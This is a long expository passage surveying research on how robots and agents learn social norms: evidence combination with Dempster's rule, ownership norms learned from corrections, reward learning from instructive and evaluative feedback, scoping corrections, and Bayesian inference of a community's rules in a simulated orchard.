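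A frame can also have just one of these slots filled. After hearing "People often sing at recitals", the system can report how often people sing there, but it has no evidence that anyone ought to. A robot built this way could record that visitors to a garage drop handbills on the floor without concluding that it should do the same. This depends on the speaker's wording showing whether a sentence describes what people do or says what they should do. Parents often use sentences like "We don't eat on the bus" to set a rule, even though the grammar is that of a description.

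### Five opinions about one bus

Olson and Forbus use five reports about eating on the bus to illustrate how the system combines evidence. The driver says you may. One friend says you should not, and another says, "Do not eat on the bus." A stranger says you should. A sign reads, "You can eat on the bus."

The system combines these reports with Dempster's rule. For two sources with masses m₁ and m₂, the combined mass of a set of possibilities C is

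m(C) = Σ m₁(A) × m₂(B) / (1 − K), summing over every pair of sets A and B whose overlap is C

K = Σ m₁(A) × m₂(B), summing over every pair with no overlap

K measures the conflict between the sources. The driver's report puts 0.9 on "optional" and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, while the first friend's puts 0.9 on "forbidden" and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Multiplying them gives four products:

- optional and forbidden: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is a contradiction, so K = 0.81
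- optional and uncommitted: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which counts for "optional"
- uncommitted and forbidden: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which counts for "forbidden"
- uncommitted and uncommitted: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which stays uncommitted

The rule throws away the 0.81 and divides the remaining masses by 0.19 so that they add up to 1 again. Repeating this for the other three reports gives the following results.

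| After the report from | Optional | Forbidden | Obligatory | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver (optional) | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| First friend (forbidden) | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0 | 0.053 |
| Second friend (forbidden) | 0.083 | 0.908 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Stranger (obligatory) | 0.076 | 0.839 | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Sign (optional) | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.043 | 0.005 |

The uncommitted mass is also the width of each value's interval. After five reports that contradict one another, the interval for "optional" is [0.476, 0.481], only 0.005 wide. The rule discarded the 99.8% of the mass that was on combinations that can't all be true, then rescaled the remaining 0.2%.

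A robot that took a narrow interval as a sign that it knew enough would stop asking about the bus when it had most reason to continue. It could tell from the even split that the reports disagree, but not why. The bus company may allow snacks but forbid hot food, in which case the driver and the friends are all correct. The simplest remedy is to store K and treat a high value as a reason to ask what the speakers meant. Another is to count the contradictory mass as uncommitted. Applied to all five reports at once, that would give [0.001, 0.999] for "optional". The wide interval would show that the matter is unsettled, but this method also discards the little that the reports establish.

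The rule also turns small majorities into near certainty. Each report favors its own value over any other by about 10 to 1, and opposing reports cancel out, so only the difference between their numbers matters. If 51 people say eating is forbidden and 50 say it is optional, "forbidden" gets a mass of 0.91 and the system accepts it. In the library survey, 42% said talking was allowed. If a similar share, 13 of 30 people, told the Companion learner that one can talk there and the other 17 said one should not, "forbidden" would get a mass of 0.9999.

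This would be reasonable if there were one right answer and each speaker had found it independently, as when several witnesses read the same number plate. But disagreement about a norm is itself a fact about the community. Speakers also influence each other, so the two friends may both be repeating what a third told them. The averaging method that Sarathy and colleagues used has its own faults, but it would keep the center of the interval near the share of people who said yes.

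The final result doesn't depend on the order of the reports, which is an improvement on the earlier learner, but the intermediate results do. After the second friend's report, the center of the interval for "forbidden" is 0.913, so the system accepts a ban that two passengers reported even though the driver's report contradicts theirs.

Olson's doctoral dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), extends the approach so that each statement can have its own reliability. If the robot gave the driver a mass of 0.9 and each friend only 0.5, "optional" would still be at [0.69, 0.77] after the three reports, instead of [0.08, 0.09]. But someone must set each speaker's reliability. Olson used 0.9 for everyone in the experiments and leaves how to choose the values to future research.

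### What the tests measured

Olson and Forbus collected 100 sentences that state a norm, half about what people ought to do and half about what they do. They wrote some themselves and simplified others from etiquette books and websites. They added 135 sentences that don't state a norm. Some came from simplified Wikipedia articles, and others described single events, such as "Karli yelled in the library."

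The system recognized all 100 norms and mistook four of the other sentences for norms, a precision of 0.96 (100 out of 104). It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had been told.

These questions test whether the system can store and retrieve a norm. After reading "People often cry at funerals", it had to answer how often someone cries at a funeral, and it interpreted the question with the same rules as the sentence. A program that filed each parsed sentence under its behavior and context would do about as well. When two sentences disagreed, the researchers asked an easier question. The system had read both that you can eat in the kitchen and that you should, so the expected answer was "permitted", which covers both.

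Nobody asked the Companion learner about eating on a tram or drinking on a bus. In later work, Olson and Forbus say that their system can't yet make inferences such as extending a smoking ban from homes to coffee shops. A three-year-old who learns a norm from one action guesses beyond what she saw, while the Companion learner relies on its teacher to generalize and put the norm into words.

Olson retested a newer version of the parser, with about fifty hand-written rules, on 50 norm sentences and 55 others. It found 48 of the norms and correctly ignored 53 of the other sentences. It gave all 48 norms the right meaning, but this depended on scores Olson had set by hand to decide between similar senses of a word, such as 20 for "having a meal" and 1 for "eating event". The parser also ignored who a norm was about, so it would have taken "Karli should not eat in the library" as a rule for everybody.

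### When one person adds an exception

Dempster's rule is meant for combining different sources. It works badly when one person revises an earlier instruction, because it treats the old and new versions as conflicting reports. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) therefore handles revisions with a defeasible logic, in which later information can overturn a conclusion.

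*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2025) applies the idea to a patient called Karli, who tells a care system, "You may share my medical records," and, "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking." When Karli's daughter asks about her mother's health, the system answers because the permission covers the request and no ban does. When the husband asks about a particular medicine, both the permission and the narrower ban cover the request, and the system refuses.

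The order of Karli's instructions matters when a broad ban conflicts with a narrower permission. The ban cancels the permission if it comes later, but otherwise the permission creates an exception to the ban. A narrow ban is an exception to a broad permission, whichever came first. The system treats any action that no permission covers as forbidden. This is the reverse of the principle of liberty that Nichols attributes to adults, though Olson's dissertation also describes a version for harmless acts, such as sitting on a couch, that permits whatever nobody has banned.

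Unlike the bus learner, this system can draw conclusions about cases nobody mentioned, if those conclusions follow logically from an instruction and NextKB. For example, if a user says it may not share preferences about drinks, it won't reveal that the user likes juice. A chatbot called SocialBot gave the right response every time in a test on 1,536 artificial dialogues. All the dialogues concerned one act, telling one user what another likes or dislikes, and Olson and Salas-Damian wrote 57 extra parsing rules for it.

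### Teachers who lie

A system that accepts a norm after one sentence is easy to mislead. In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2022) tried to prevent the worst results by giving the Companion learner five principles that no teacher can change. Four prohibit harming an agent, acting unfairly, restricting someone's freedom and blocking access to resources, and the fifth makes helping obligatory.

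When the system evaluates an action, it first checks whether the answer follows from a principle. It uses what people have told it only if none of the principles settles the question. Even if a thousand people tell it that kicking dogs is good, the prohibition on harm still applies, because NextKB classes a dog as an agent and kicking an agent as a way of harming it.

To test this, the researchers took 133 descriptions of bad behavior from studies of moral development and reversed the evaluations. In this "Inverted World", teachers say that people should hit each other and eat with their fingers. Removing duplicates left 109 cases, 34 about morality and 75 about convention.

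| Cases | With principles | Without principles |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases judged correctly | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| – covered by a prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| – covered by the obligation to help | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Inverted conventions adopted | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The zeros are expected, since a system without principles only repeats what it has heard. The difference between prohibitions and obligations is more informative. Forbidding harm rules out every way of harming, but an obligation to help doesn't make every way of helping obligatory, so the system can't infer that one must share. When a teacher falsely tells it that helping an injured person is forbidden, it usually accepts the lie despite the principle that one must help.

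The perfect score on prohibitions also depended on the researchers' preparation. Where the original studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, the researchers chose the label that fit their principles. Olson's dissertation, which describes the experiment with seven principles, reports adding 120 facts and 20 rules to the knowledge base. The system may do worse on wrongs the researchers did not prepare it for. It also failed to classify talking back to a teacher as a convention, because it linked the act with harm.

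The bottom row of the table counts as a success, because a robot should be able to adopt unfamiliar customs. But the same result means that the principles offer almost no protection against lies about ordinary norms. A prankster could teach a library robot to shout at the tables, and no principle about harm would obviously stop it. For such norms, the robot needs some way to judge the person giving the instructions.

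### Instruction in the DIARC architecture

Matthias Scheutz's group at Tufts University has built that kind of check into DIARC, an architecture for robots that take spoken instructions. Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams write in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* that the robot has to work out whether the speaker is authorized to give an instruction and whether the robot can and should follow it. If the robot refuses, it gives its reasons, so an honest teacher can find out what went wrong. The authorization check helps against a stranger, but not against an authorized person who lies.

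Scheutz, Williams and colleagues write in *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture* that a DIARC robot can learn norms, actions, concepts and rules from a single instruction. The group first demonstrated such learning on two robots in *Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, which covered objects and actions but not norms.

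In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) let a user add and remove norms in ordinary language and ask what would happen if the norms were different. Explicit removal is useful because one authorized person can retract an outdated norm in one sentence. With the bus learner, if ten people had said that drinks were forbidden in the library and the library then lifted the ban, eleven people would have to say so before the system accepted the change.

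An instruction usually covers fewer situations than the robot will meet. Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, propose that a DIARC robot fill the gaps by analogy. A kitchen robot is about to bring a knife to a chef whose back is turned. It compares the plan with three stored scenes and scores how similar they are in structure:

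- someone surprises a person from behind and hits them with a baseball bat (0.4465)
- someone surprises a person from behind with flowers (0.4285)
- someone carrying a hot saucepan warns people before passing behind them (0.2910)

The closest match, the bat scene, is a moral violation, so the robot changes its plan and decides to warn the chef first. The saucepan scene then becomes the closest match, and the robot goes ahead. It needs no rule about knives to do this. But the bat scene scored only 0.018 higher than the flowers scene. If the flowers had scored slightly higher, the robot would have walked up behind the chef with a knife and no warning. The paper proposes the method and works through an example, but it doesn't show how often such comparisons would go wrong in practice.

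### Language models as parsers

Hand-written rules limit the wordings teachers can use. Someone who tells the robot, "Nobody minds a sandwich, but leave the curry at home," gives a permission and a prohibition but uses none of the words in the table of wordings. Current language models can turn a sentence like this into two norm frames without new rules for each phrasing, so a designer could replace the parser with a language model. The rest of the system could stay the same, including the separate slots, the record of who said what and the method of combining reports.

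Olson and colleagues object that people can manipulate language models, and that the models lack a solid theoretical foundation for reasoning about norms. This is a stronger argument against letting a model decide what is permitted than against using one to interpret sentences. But interpretation can also introduce errors. When the Companion rules can't interpret a sentence, they produce no frame, and the robot can ask the speaker to rephrase it. A language model will nearly always produce an interpretation, and it may add a context that the speaker never mentioned or replace an unusual local rule with the more common one from its training.

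Olson suggests asking the speaker when a word is ambiguous, and that would work here too. Before storing the frame, the robot could ask, "So sandwiches are fine on any bus, but hot food never is?" The teacher might then add that the rule applies only at rush hour.

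## Learning from a teacher's corrections

A robot told only "Don't!" has to infer the rule behind the correction. Researchers have tried two ways of learning from such corrections: turning them into explicit rules about objects and their owners, or into a numerical rating of each action.

### Whose mug it is

In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) imagine a cleaning robot that picks up a mug and hears, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot can learn from this correction that the mug is Casey's, that it should leave the mug alone, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. Their system separately stores probabilities of who owns what, permissions for single objects, and general norms such as "do not throw away anything that somebody owns." It allows any action that no norm or permission forbids.

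Each object has a separate ownership probability for each person. An object's probabilities can add up to more than 1 because two people may share it. If the robot is 75% sure that somebody owns a wallet, the norm against throwing away owned things applies to the wallet with a probability of 0.75. The robot doesn't throw the wallet away if that probability is above the user's threshold.

The system learns norms from three kinds of input.

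1. If a teacher forbids an action on some object and no norm covers the case, the robot starts from a ban on doing that to anything. It then adds conditions, such as the object's owner, color or location, so that the ban covers as few permitted cases as possible.
2. If a teacher permits something that a norm forbids, the robot cuts an exception out of the norm, trying not to free any cases that teachers have forbidden.
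3. If a teacher states a norm outright, the robot adopts it, adding conditions where it contradicts earlier cases.

The third step narrows the meaning of what people say but never widens it. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only "Don't touch it while I'm using it," but almost never means "Don't touch anyone's stuff."

The robot estimates owners in two ways. A classifier for each person predicts what is theirs from an object's position and color and from how recently each person handled it. The robot can then revise this estimate with Bayes' rule when a teacher forbids an action on the object:

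P(A owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | A owns it) × P(A owns it) / P(forbidden)

The classifier supplies the prior, P(A owns it), and the robot's current norms supply the other two terms.

### Three objects and two owners

Suppose a robot is clearing a table in the care home where Ana lives. It throws away a newspaper that belongs to nobody, and when no one objects, it records this as permitted. It then reaches for a red scarf that it knows is Ana's, and she stops it. A ban on throwing anything away would wrongly cover the newspaper, so the norm needs a condition. Three conditions fit equally well: somebody owns the object, Ana owns it, or it is red. Suppose the robot picks the first, and the resulting norm correctly predicts the next 20 permissions around the building.

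The third object is a blue mug. Based on its location, the classifier gives a 40% chance that it is Ben's and a 10% chance that it is Ana's. The chance that at least one of them owns it is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 46%. This is below the robot's 50% threshold, so it tries to throw the mug away, and a nurse says, "Not that." The nurse doesn't mention an owner, but the norm that the robot learned from the scarf forbids throwing away anything Ben owns, so the probability that the mug is his rises to 1 × 0.40 / 0.46 = 87%.

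The robot's conclusion is only as reliable as the norm it learned from the earlier cases. The next table shows what the robot would believe after the nurse's remark if it had learned one of the other two norms.

| Norm against throwing away | Probability of a ban before the remark | Ben owns the mug | Ana owns the mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| what anybody owns | 46% | 87% | 22% |
| what Ana owns | 10% | 40% | 100% |
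| red things | 0% | 40% | 10% |

With the norm about Ana's things, the robot becomes certain that the mug is hers, because nothing else it knows could explain the ban. The formula doesn't account for reasons outside the robot's norms, such as the mug being full of hot tea. With the norm about red things, the robot learns nothing about who owns the mug, because that norm doesn't depend on ownership.

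A surprising correction may therefore mean that the robot is wrong about the owner or about the norm. In Tan and colleagues' system, the robot looks for new norms if more than 10% of the teachers' permissions conflict with its current ones. Otherwise it keeps its norms and revises its beliefs about the owner. In the example, the mug was one conflict among more than 20 cases, which is below the threshold. A single conflict among fewer than ten permissions always exceeds 10%, so a robot that is new to a place will always look for new norms first. The researchers chose this shortcut because they had no principled prior over norms, which Bayesian rule learners have.

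The robot also learns norms only from what people have said about owners and what the classifier predicts. They exclude owners that the robot inferred from norms, because it could otherwise treat a mistaken guess as evidence for that same guess.

### What the ownership tests found

The simulated tests used 20 colored blocks. Three people owned five each, and nobody owned the other five. The robot had to learn not to throw away any block that someone owned, not to pick up the second person's blocks, and not to collect red ones. The table shows how many permissions it predicted correctly, averaged over 100 trials, after a teacher gave it the permissions for some or all of the blocks.

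| What the robot knew about owners | All 20 blocks | 10 blocks | 5 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| 40% to 80% sure | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

Tan and colleagues compare these figures with 58.3% for a robot that assumes everything is allowed. But each of the three actions has the same answer for about three quarters of the blocks, so a robot that learned only the usual answer for each action would score about 75%. The robot hardly did better than this with five blocks but clearly did with ten, at least when it knew the owners.

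The table also shows that knowing the owners helps the robot learn norms. The evidence that norms help it infer owners is weaker. After learning the owners of half the blocks, the robot identified the owners of the rest with 90% accuracy, with or without using norms. The teacher in this test named the owners along with the permissions, so norms could add little information. Tan and colleagues say that the robot infers the correct owners when it receives only permissions, but they give no figures.

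In a more realistic test, the robot started with no norms and tried to collect or throw away all 20 blocks, while a simulated teacher corrected each mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes in each task. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have made 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing away. A robot that refused to throw anything away would have made only five mistakes in that task, though it could not have known this in advance. The robot received few corrections, but each one gave the true permissions and, where they mattered, the true owners. The robot also treated each uncorrected action as confirmation.

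The physical tests on Baxter, a two-armed robot, were three filmed demonstrations that did not measure success rates. In one, a user stopped the robot from throwing away a red object by saying, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot then left the other red objects alone, correctly predicting that they were also the user's. Later, a second user asked it to throw one of them away, and it refused. When he claimed the object as his own, it obeyed. A false claim would also work, since the robot accepts any claim of ownership. In another demonstration, after examples of three forbidden objects with owners and one permitted object without an owner, the robot refused to pick up the next owned object.

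Later work has concentrated on finding the owner. Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Is This?*, point out that the last person to use something may only have borrowed it, as when a child uses a parent's computer. Their system gives a language model each object's usage history and a short description of each person's role and occupation. It keeps everyone who scores above a cutoff as a candidate, setting the cutoff so that the candidates should include a true owner at least 80% of the time, and asks about objects that remain in doubt. In a simulated home with 34 objects and three people, it identified the exact set of owners 98.8% of the time. However, it could ask as many questions as there were objects, so this figure doesn't measure what it can infer without help. One early wrong guess about a cup remained uncorrected after 20 rounds of questions, because guesses about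 related objects reinforced each other.

*COOL* (2026) goes further in avoiding questions, using no labels or dialogue. Its physical robot explores an office and infers who owns what from long-term observation. Neither system learns what ownership forbids, so a robot that knows the cup is Tom's still needs someone to tell it whether it may wash the cup.

### Being told what to do and being told how well it went

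A teacher may also grade the robot's action without mentioning an object or a rule. Rosen, Hsiung and colleagues (2022), in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, built a learner that accepts both instructive feedback, which names the action the robot should take, and evaluative feedback, which scores the action it took on a scale such as −2 to 2.

The same team explains the method in a shorter paper, *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022). The robot keeps a reward function, which gives a value to each type of room. It uses these values to plan and to calculate π(a | s), the probability that it will take action a in situation s. Feedback changes the values through one of two quantities that training tries to make as small as possible:

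instruction: −log π(the action the teacher named | s)

evaluation: −f × log π(the action the robot took | s), where f is the grade

An instruction makes the named action more likely. A positive grade makes the action the robot took more likely, and a negative grade makes it less likely.

Suppose the robot stands at a crossing and gives each of four directions a probability of 25%. For simplicity, assume the training step directly changes its preference for each direction, with a step size of 1. If the teacher says "Go left," the probability of left rises to 48% and each of the others falls to about 17%. If instead the robot goes up and gets a grade of −1, the probability of up falls to 11% and each of the others rises to 30%. The robot can learn from this grade that up was wrong, but it still has to guess which of the other three directions is right.

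*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats ratings as numbers to predict, but treats a correction as a comparison in which the corrected behavior is preferred to the original. Using corrections this way requires an improved version of the behavior, which "Don't!" alone does not provide.

In Hsiung and colleagues' tests, a robot tries to reach a goal on a grid of 5 by 10 cells. The cells come in five colors, some of which mark prohibited rooms. The robot learns a value for each color rather than for each cell, so a correction in one room changes what it does in every room of that color. But floor color is the only context it has, so a ward that is off limits only during doctors' rounds would need a second color.

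Storing norms as rewards also lets a big enough benefit outweigh any violation. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, object that an ordinary reward function does not separate a community's norms from one person's preferences. They suggest making efficiency a mild norm, with a strength of perhaps 0.3 on a scale from −1 (strongly forbidden) to 1 (strongly required), so that the robot weighs it against other norms. They would penalize the robot for violations but not reward it for compliance, because otherwise it could collect endless rewards for all the prohibitions it isn't breaking.

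### How much feedback the robot needed

Hsiung and colleagues trained the robot with simulated teachers. One kind of teacher graded each move relative to the robot's current habits and their long-term consequences. Robots that gave much weight to the future reached the goal but broke many norms, while robots that gave it little weight broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal. Another kind of teacher compared each move with the best one available and lowered the grade further if the move broke a norm. With this teacher, robots that gave much weight to the future learned to reach the goal and avoid the prohibited rooms.

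The researchers then mixed instructions with grades of the second kind. More instruction tended to mean fewer violations, and more grading, more success in reaching the goal. A mixture of 70% instructions and 30% grades gave the best compromise, although the exact proportions made only a modest difference.

Hsiung and colleagues count training episodes rather than corrections, so their results don't show how many corrections the robot needs. Their learning curves cover 100 episodes of up to 100 moves, with feedback at every move, so the robot received at most 10,000 pieces of feedback. The actual number must be far lower because the robot learns to take shorter routes, but it is probably still much higher than the six corrections in the block tasks.

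The later paper by Rosen and colleagues suggests a way to reduce it. Their robot learned faster and performed better when the teacher could say which rooms were acceptable, instead of commenting on how it moved through them. In a grid with five colors, one statement per color would establish which rooms to avoid, whereas a teacher who comments on single moves repeats the same fact at every doorway. The subject of the feedback may therefore matter more than whether it is an instruction or a grade.

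Combining instructions with evaluative feedback can save a lot of training. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), this sped up learning by 80% in a simulated object-sorting task, even though nobody had told the robot what the instructions meant.

### How people teach, and how their trust changes

People change their strategy while teaching, unlike simulated teachers, which follow a fixed one. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. At each point they could instruct the robot or evaluate the action it proposed, and 89.5% used both methods. Their choices depended on how hard the task was, what the robot had just done and how much progress it had made.

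The study shows that people adapt their choice between instructing and evaluating, which supports building robots that accept both kinds of feedback. People may not adapt their grades too, but if they do, they may praise a clumsy attempt from a beginner and criticize the same attempt a week later. This would make the feedback harder to interpret, and in the simulations, grades that depended on the robot's current habits produced inconsistent behavior.

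Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, report that people's choice of teaching method follows their emerging trust in the robot as well as its performance. In later experiments, Chi and Malle (2024) found that interactive teaching itself builds trust and restores it after a loss, even if the robot learns imperfectly (*Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*). Tarakli (2026), in a doctoral thesis on teachable robots, found that deeper involvement made people feel more invested in the robot, but that their opinion of it depended strongly on its transparency and behavior.

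More trust can hinder learning, because a teacher who trusts the robot may watch it less closely. A robot that treats silence as permission, as the one in the block tasks did, would then record its unnoticed mistakes as approved. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) question the standard assumptions about when people step in, and examine how corrections depend on the robot's competence and on how easily people can read its movements. To the extent that corrections do depend on these factors, a teacher's silence means different things for different robots.

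### Wrong act, object, place or person

Suppose a robot sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and hears, "Not there." The person may want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce the "reach" of a correction, the set of later situations to which it applies. If the laptop is moved to the middle of the table, the original spot is fine if the rule is about the laptop but still wrong if it is about the edge.

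Their learner combines three ways of predicting whether an action will be acceptable: a memory of earlier scenes, about 1,800 candidate rules, and a statistical model for requirements that those rules can't express. If it has already had feedback on the same action in a nearly identical scene, it uses the prediction from memory. Otherwise, it weights each method in proportion to how well that method predicted earlier feedback. The learner also ignores failed movements, so that it doesn't infer from a dropped glass that the place is forbidden.

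The rule learner assumes that any verdict has a 5% chance of being misleading. If it starts with even odds on the laptop rule and the edge rule, the correction "Not there" leaves them even, because both rules predicted it. If the person accepts the original spot after the laptop has moved, the odds become 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, in favor of the laptop rule. The learner may ask a question when its best option has between a 25% and a 75% chance of being acceptable, so it could also settle it by asking.

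If it does neither, whether it discovers its error depends on the kind of error. A robot that reads a correction too narrowly will repeat its mistake and be corrected again, but one that reads it too broadly will avoid an action that would have been fine, and may never learn this because nobody comments on what it didn't do. The simulated teacher in the block tasks prevented this by also correcting the robot when it wrongly held back, but a real teacher would first have to notice that the robot had held back.

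Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the learner that asked no questions on 150 simulated sites. At each site, it began with four jobs in which it received a verdict on every option. The researchers had removed the type of rule actually in force from the learner's candidates. In new situations, it took 12.4 wrong actions per 100 jobs, compared with 15.1 for a learner that relied only on memory. When situations repeated, the figures were 6.9 and 9.4.

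They also compared their learner with an agent built on a recent GPT-6.1 model that had its own memory and editable rules. The learner completed 96 of 120 simulated robot jobs acceptably, and the language-model agent completed 94. The learner asked fewer questions (6 against 11) but chose more wrong actions (13 against 9). In the 30 jobs that followed an unannounced change of rule, the learner made 9 wrong choices and the agent made 4. Old corrections can still affect a robot's choices after the rule behind them no longer applies. All the feedback was simulated and correct, which makes the task easier than learning from people who hesitate, disagree or say nothing.

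Each of these systems can interpret a correction only because its designers ruled out most of the correction's possible meanings in advance. The table shows the possible meanings left for each system.

| What may be wrong | Tan and colleagues | Hsiung and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | The teacher specifies the action | The latest move | The choice of object or target |
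| The object | Its owner, color or area | Not represented | Its type, color or position |
| The place | The area it is in | The color of the room | Its position relative to other things |
| The person | The owner, but not who is acting | Not represented | Not represented |

The first row leaves out a difficulty that a robot would face among people. In the block tasks, the robot had to pick up a block before it could throw it away. If a person says "Don't!" as the robot reaches out, it can't tell whether picking up the block or throwing it away is forbidden. The simulated teacher told the robot whether each action was permitted, so the tests did not measure how well it would handle this ambiguity.

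Malle and colleagues suggest that the teacher should say what kind of mistake a robot has made. In their proposed Norm Learning Game, a robot describes what it plans to do in a hospital, and people correct the plan before it acts. A teacher can tell the robot that it has misjudged the context ("No, we aren't in the patient room"), that it is missing a norm, or that it has given a norm the wrong strength. The robot can then change the right part of its knowledge. The game also lets the robot safely make the mistakes that reveal prohibitions. However, teachers have to diagnose the error, when they may know only that something looked wrong.

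Explaining a norm takes a teacher longer than saying "Don't!", but the explanation can guide the agent in more situations. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) compare instructions about what to do with descriptions of what people value. They show that instructions work better for agents with little autonomy, and descriptions for agents with more. A robot that works mostly alone therefore benefits more from hearing "People mind when you move their things" than "Put that down."

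Stating a norm clearly doesn't guarantee that a robot will follow it. *NormAct* (2026) tested AI planners on household-style tasks with unspoken norms, such as staying out of private rooms. The planners complied with that norm in 0.7% of cases without a hint and in 71.3% when given a specific cue. Compliance with the norm of returning shared objects rose from zero to 50%. If a robot breaks a norm that the teacher has named, the teacher can't be sure whether it misunderstood the norm or failed to use it in its plan.

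The bottom row of the table shows the largest gap. Suppose a librarian stops a robot on its way behind the checkout desk. Tan and colleagues' system could learn that the area is off limits to the robot, but no one else, because all its norms concern its own actions. That would be enough to keep the robot out, but not for it to tell a visitor whether she may go there or to understand why the librarian can.

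## Inferring a community's rules by Bayesian reasoning

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner that watches a group of agents, assumes that they all follow one set of norms, and works out which norms would best explain their behavior. Unlike a robot that learns from being corrected, it does not need anyone to correct it, and it learns what others may do as well as what it may do itself.

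### Detours as evidence

The learner also assumes that each agent has its own goals. An agent that cares only about those goals will take the easiest route to them, so a harder detour suggests that a norm forbids the easier route.

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, had earlier proposed that people reason like this. In their example, a visitor to a foreign cafeteria sees someone carry a tray across the room to return it. That person may enjoy returning trays or may be following a norm. Watching other diners helps the visitor tell which, because tastes differ while a norm is shared. Suppose 30% of diners would return their trays without a norm and 90% would with one. Seeing one diner return a tray then multiplies the odds that there is a norm by 3, and seeing three diners do so multiplies them by 27.

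Tan and Ong gave 200 Americans two short stories, one about a diner with a tray and one about litter. Participants thought a norm less likely if the diner left the tray behind, and more likely again if an onlooker then asked the diner to return it. Three models that combined norms with personal desires matched such judgments well, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. A model with norms but no desires reached only 0.38 for the tray and 0.46 for litter. A model with only desires reached 0.94 for the tray and 0.77 for litter, so the tray story was a weak test of whether people need the idea of a norm.

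### An orchard with rules

Oldenburg and Tan's agents live in a simulated orchard adapted from DeepMind's Melting Pot games. They earn one point for each apple they eat and receive a small penalty for each action. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby and more slowly as the river gets dirty, so some agents have to clean it. Every agent has its own territory and a visible role: cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian".

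Researchers call a setting like this a Markov game. Several agents act at each step, their actions change the state of the world, and each agent receives its own rewards. Oldenburg and Tan's norm-augmented Markov game adds two things for each agent: a set of beliefs about which norms the others follow, and a cost for breaking norms it believes in. The agent then tries to maximize

own reward − Σ P(norm) × cost of breaking it, summing over every norm the action breaks

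Norms come in two forms.

- A prohibition consists of a type of action and a forbidden effect. For example, an agent must not move to a cell if that cell holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory.
- An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, if the river is more than 30% dirty and the agent is a cleaner, it must clean the river within 20 steps.

The trigger can include a role, so the learner can represent a duty that applies to only some members of the community. There is no separate form for permissions, because agents may do anything that no norm rules out.

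An agent usually plans how to collect apples while avoiding prohibited effects. When something triggers an obligation, the agent switches to a plan to fulfill it, then returns to collecting apples. If several obligations are waiting, the agent fulfills them in the order they arose.

### From a plan to a probability

To judge whether a step is evidence for a norm, the learner does the other agent's planning for it, once with the norm and once without. Planning gives each action a value Q, the reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plans well afterward. The learner converts these values into probabilities:

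P(action | state, norm) = exp(Q of that action) / Σ exp(Q of each possible action)

Better actions are more likely, but the formula leaves room for mistakes.

Suppose an agent is standing next to a neighbor's apple, and its own nearest apple is farther away. An apple is worth 1, each step of delay reduces its value by 10%, and breaking a norm costs 1, as in Oldenburg and Tan's tests. If a norm forbids taking other people's apples, the neighbor's apple is worth 1 − 1 = 0. The table ignores all other actions and the small cost of moving.

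| Extra steps to its own apple | Probability of the detour with the norm | Probability without it | Odds for the norm from one detour | Detours needed to go from 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 45% | 1.5 to 1 | 14 |
| 10 | 59% | 34% | 1.7 to 1 | 11 |
| 20 | 53% | 29% | 1.8 to 1 | 10 |

Long detours are less likely than short ones, with or without the norm, but they are stronger evidence for it. If the agent takes the neighbor's apple when its own is only two steps farther, the likelihood ratio is 1.8 to 1 against the norm.

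In the tests, the learner started with a belief of 0.05 in every candidate norm, which is odds of 1 to 19. If each observation is twice as likely with the norm as without it, eight observations bring the odds to 256 to 19, a belief of 0.93. A ninth brings them to 512 to 19, a belief of 0.96, which is above the learner's threshold of 0.95.

As with the belief intervals, the designer decides how much one observation changes the learner's beliefs. If the penalty for breaking a norm were 3 instead of 1, the two-step detour would favor the norm by 2.1 to 1, and eight or nine such detours would be enough.

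Ideally, the learner would compare whole sets of norms, but 68 candidate norms can form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets. Oldenburg and Tan therefore update each norm separately, as if it were the only one that could be in force. This simplification, known as a mean-field approximation, makes the method feasible but causes many of its errors.

### What it learned in 300 steps

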